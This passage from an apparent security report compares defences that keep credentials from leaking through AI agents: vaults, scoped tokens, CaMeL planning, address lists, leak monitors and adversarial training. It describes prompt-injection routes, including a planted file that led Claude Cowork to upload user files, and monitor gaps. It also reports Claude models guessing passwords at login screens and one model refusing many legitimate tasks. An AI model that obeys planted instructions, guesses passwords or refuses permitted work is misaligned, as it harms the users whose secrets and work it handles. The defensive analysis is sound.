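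In the order-service example, the company moves the database password into a vault and deletes it from the settings file, because the assistant would otherwise still read it there. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that a sandbox doesn't protect a secret in a project file that the agent can open. When the assistant follows the planted line, the attacker now gets a settings file without the password.

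The vault protects the existing credential, but the attacker can still misuse the assistant's access, as in the earlier case of the copied customer table. If the assistant's database account can create users, the attacker can also ask the assistant to create one with a password the attacker chooses.

### Credentials that expire or do less

A short-lived credential stops working after minutes or hours, which helps most when a leak is accidental and nobody finds it for a while. Chen and colleagues report that 89.6% of the credentials that skills leaked were immediately exploitable, and the website keys that Demir and colleagues found had been public for an average of twelve months. A token that lasted an hour would have expired long before most strangers found it.

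Expiry does less against a prepared attacker. The temporary credentials in AgentCorruption lasted long enough for Zenity's researchers to poison other agents' memories.

A narrowly scoped credential permits only a few actions. To fix a mistyped database address, the assistant needs to confirm that the database responds at the correct one. It can do this with an account that can connect but can't read the customer table, so a planted request for the table would fail. But the company has to know in advance what each repair requires. If a later fault is in the customer table, the assistant can't fix it until somebody widens its access.

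Anthropic gives each session of Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant, a token with reduced permissions that can be revoked without affecting the user's login. It doesn't rely on narrow scope alone, arguing that a limited token "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do" with it, and that Claude keeps getting smarter. Neither Anthropic nor Kenney and colleagues measured how much expiry or narrow scope reduces losses. The best evidence for narrow scope comes from cases like AgentCorruption, where excess permissions caused most of the damage.

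### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025, lets an agent use hostile text without letting that text choose the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes the whole task as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. Where a step involves making sense of outside text, a second model reads the text and returns a value. This model can't call tools.
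4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. It checks those tags against a set of rules before each tool call.

For the order service, the program might read the log, extract the address that failed, compare it with the settings file and correct the file. The planted line reaches only the second model and can't add a web request, because the program has no such step.

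Injected text can still make the second model return a false address. If the interpreter wrote that address into the settings file, the order service would try to log in to the attacker's machine and might give it the password. The tags exist to prevent this, for example through a rule that no address from a public log may go into the settings file.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models and on teams of agents. For the teams, they split AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and added an orchestrator to assign work. Each attack rate in this table comes from 949 runs.

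| Model | Legitimate tasks completed, no CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL greatly reduced successful attacks on the two models that were easy to attack. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL is probably due to incompetence, since it also failed most of its legitimate tasks. CaMeL could not improve GPT-5.5's result in this test, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5. They also switched off the rules in step 4, so the test measured the effect of planning in advance but not protection against attacks like the false address.

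On 112 normal tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the planner writes its program before it receives any.

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks in the AgentDojo version, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks. (A model that refused 52 tasks could complete at most 46%, so this count and the 69.1% in the table can't describe the same runs.)

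CaMeL is least suited to tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. If an engineer asks the assistant to find out why orders are failing, the planner has to write a program without reading the log, so it must include steps for every fault the log might show. If the cause is a fault the planner left out, the program can't handle it. A request to do whatever a support ticket says is harder still, because the instructions themselves are in outside text that the planner can't read. Letting the planner read the log or the ticket would solve the problem but make prompt injection possible again.

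The guarantee also has gaps. Outside text can influence which of the planner's branches runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features the interpreter inherits from Python make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. Because CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, it offers no protection if an attacker persuades the engineer to paste in a harmful one.

### When one protected agent instructs another

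The 0.5% and 0.4% in the table correspond to about nine successful attacks, all of which worked the same way. The orchestrator received a planted instruction as data and did not follow it, but copied the data into a message to another agent, whose planner treated the whole message as its user's request. The order-service assistant would make this mistake if it asked the reporting agent to write up the repair and pasted the poisoned log line into the request.

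Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that protecting each agent separately can't rule this out in any team where one agent reads untrusted text. They assume only that some user request would lead an agent to pass a tool's result to another agent, as teams of agents are designed to do.

The proposed defence, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the log line never reaches the receiving planner. Ordinary software enforces this separation, whereas the sender labels that Lee and Tiwari tested left the decision to the model. No attack succeeded on any of the five models, but only nine had succeeded without the defence, so the result adds little to the strong argument from the design. The extra loss in performance on AssetOpsBench was 3.2 points on average and less than one point for the two strongest models.

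### Closing the exits

A simpler way to restrict data is to list the internet addresses an agent may contact. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how such a list failed in Claude Cowork. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic, which the product has to contact to work.

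Anthropic concluded that approving an address approves everything a program can do there. It added a proxy that rejects any request to Anthropic that doesn't carry the session's own token. An order-service assistant that is allowed to contact GitHub has the same weakness, because anyone can open a GitHub account to receive stolen files.

A person can also check each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, which Anthropic attributes partly to fatigue. The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were presumably harmless. Anthropic then added a sandbox that blocks network access by default and allows routine work without asking, which cut the number of requests by 84%. It also built an automatic reviewer. The reviewer catches about 83% of actions in which Claude oversteps its task, and it wrongly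 blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. The 83% figure covers overeager behaviour, so the reviewer may do better or worse against a deliberate attack.

### Detecting a leak in progress

PRISM and secret scanners look for credentials in the text an agent writes. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* combines three other kinds of monitor:

- **Hidden-state signals.** Software reads the model's internal activity just before it starts to write, and compares it with activity on harmless prompts. It can raise an alarm before any text exists, and in tests it still worked when the attacker asked for the secret in altered form.
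- **Planted fake credentials.** The context contains fakes that look like real keys, and any fake in the output triggers an alarm.
- **A running total.** Software estimates how much each reply reveals about the secrets and adds up the estimates over the conversation.

The paper tested them on attack prompts from public benchmarks and on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
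|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Search for fake credentials in the output | 30% | 0% |
| Hidden-state signals | 88% | 1.5% |
| Fake credentials and running total | 71% | 0.8% |
| All three monitors | 94% | 1.8% |

Attacks are rare in most workplaces, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, most of the combined system's alarms would be false. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the system would raise about 180 false alarms for every attack. If each alarm stops the agent, every false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

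The hidden-state monitor works only if the defender can read the model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial models. A company that rents a model could use only the 71% version.

Fakes are useful only if the attacker can't tell them from real keys. If an attacker picks at random among one real key and nine fakes, the chance of picking a fake is 90%. But the database password is on a labelled line in the settings file, and an attacker can use a planted instruction to request that line. Fakes work much better alongside a vault, because then every credential the model can see is fake.

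To test slow leaks, the researchers wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns each, in which an attacker extracted a secret a little at a time. The running total caught 90% of them, at turn nine on average, while a filter that judged each turn separately caught 12%. The paper reports no false blocks, but every conversation contained an attack, so the test gives little evidence about whether long, harmless conversations would be blocked.

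The running total also can't catch a fast leak on its own. It counts at most about 4.1 bits per turn and intervenes at nine or ten bits, so it needs at least three turns to act. If an attacker gets the whole password in one reply, one of the other monitors has to catch it. An attacker can also reset the count by starting a new conversation.

As the paper acknowledges, none of this covers credentials in the arguments of tool calls, which is the most serious gap for agents. The prototype wasn't built to detect the order-service assistant putting the password into a web request, which is how most of the thefts discussed in this report would work.

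### Training models to resist

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) makes the most detailed public case for training as a defence. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to attack other models, rewarding it for each successful injection and rewarding the defending models for resisting and still finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which OpenAI then used to train GPT-5.6. The Hacker News (2026) lists the theft of Amazon cloud credentials and the forwarding of API keys among the sample attacks.

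OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One type of attack that had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time now works less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also checked for false refusals and found no loss of ordinary abilities. If that holds up, training has a big advantage over CaMeL, which makes even strong models worse at completing tasks.

Other developers' figures are similarly low, though the tests differ too much for a ranking.

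| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's test, one attempt | about 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's test, 100 adaptive attempts | 5–6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

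The GPT-6 figures come from Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, and the Fable 5 figure comes from Digital Applied (2026). Both report the developers' results second-hand. For a company whose assistant reads a public log, GPT-6 Sol's indirect injection rate is the relevant one, and it means that about one attack in 35 works.

All of these rates depend on the attacker. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Human attackers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, so the human result alone would have made the model look far safer than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% could be misleading in the same way, because it measures resistance to the attacker that the model trained against. OpenAI used scenarios that were new to the model, but a different attacker might try different kinds of attack.

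Defences that passed a fixed test have later failed against adapted attacks. The special characters that Lee and Tiwari tested as a defence lost most of their effect once the researchers adapted the attack. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of ten defences that found none robust. Appen, which sells AI testing, argues that a score above 97% mainly shows that a benchmark has become too easy for the model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses long business tasks, may be a harder benchmark. PromptArmor, which also sells security products, says this is the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon.

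Newer models can be worse in some respects. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 does. An attacker posing as a member of the database team would exploit this weakness.

### Whether better models can be enough

The argument for relying on better models is that resistance improves with computing power, as other abilities do. OpenAI's attackers and defenders have both become stronger with each round of training, and current models help make later ones safer. A well-trained model can also make distinctions that a fixed rule can't. For example, whether the database team should have the password on a given day depends on who is asking and why, which a list of approved addresses can't settle.

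Anthropic first considers how much damage a failure could do. Training makes failures less likely, but companies keep giving agents more access, so each failure can do more damage. If training makes failures ten times rarer while the agent's access becomes ten times as valuable, the expected loss stays the same. Any defence that depends on a model's judgement will sometimes miss an attack, and in Anthropic's view only a fixed boundary limits the damage when that happens.

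Anthropic's best evidence is an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the computer's Amazon credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says the model had no suspicious signs to detect because the request came from its user. That seems too generous, since sending a credentials file to an unknown address is odd whoever asks, and a model could learn to question such a request. But the exercise shows that resistance to malicious instructions in web pages and emails doesn't help when the attacker goes through the user.

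A model can also misuse credentials without any attacker. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen without supplying the password, every Claude model it tested tried to guess it in every run. Some training tasks had accidentally rewarded such guessing. Making models more resistant to attackers wouldn't prevent this, but running them in a sandbox without access to valuable accounts would limit the harm.

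Limits enforced outside the model have also failed. In the Cowork leak, the part that failed was a network filter Anthropic had written itself. Such limits must also allow the actions an agent's job requires, and an attacker can ask the agent to take those same actions.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than their arguments suggest. OpenAI says it will keep combining training with layered safeguards and monitoring, and in a post about its Atlas browser it calls prompt injection a long-term challenge, like the scams that target people. Anthropic trains its models to resist injection and relies on that training wherever it can't build a boundary. They still disagree about whether to rely on training or a boundary when a single failure would be very harmful. The case for a boundary is stronger for credentials than for the customer table, because an agent can usually do its work without seeing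 the password but may have to read the table.

### Which defence covers which route

The table includes the address check from the tests with fake login pages, which reduced leaks and false refusals together for most models.

| Defence | Injected instructions | Deception | Spread between agents | Misuse of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Protects the credential even if the agent obeys | Protects the credential even if the agent is fooled | Leaves no credential to pass on | No protection |
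| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Block whatever is outside the scope |
| CaMeL | Stops new actions from text the agent reads, but not from the user's request | Helps only if a rule covers the recipient | Needs separate channels for instructions and data | Blocks actions missing from the plan |
| List of approved addresses | Blocks other destinations | Blocks other destinations | Little effect on approved channels | Little effect at approved addresses |
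| Hidden-state signals, fake credentials and running total | Catch most attacks in tests, but not in tool arguments | Not tested | Not tested | No protection |
| Training | Stops most attempts, fewer against a persistent attacker | Depends on the model, with some newer ones worse | Depends on the model | Helps if the model refuses the request |
| Address check | No protection | Catches most fake login pages | No protection | No protection |
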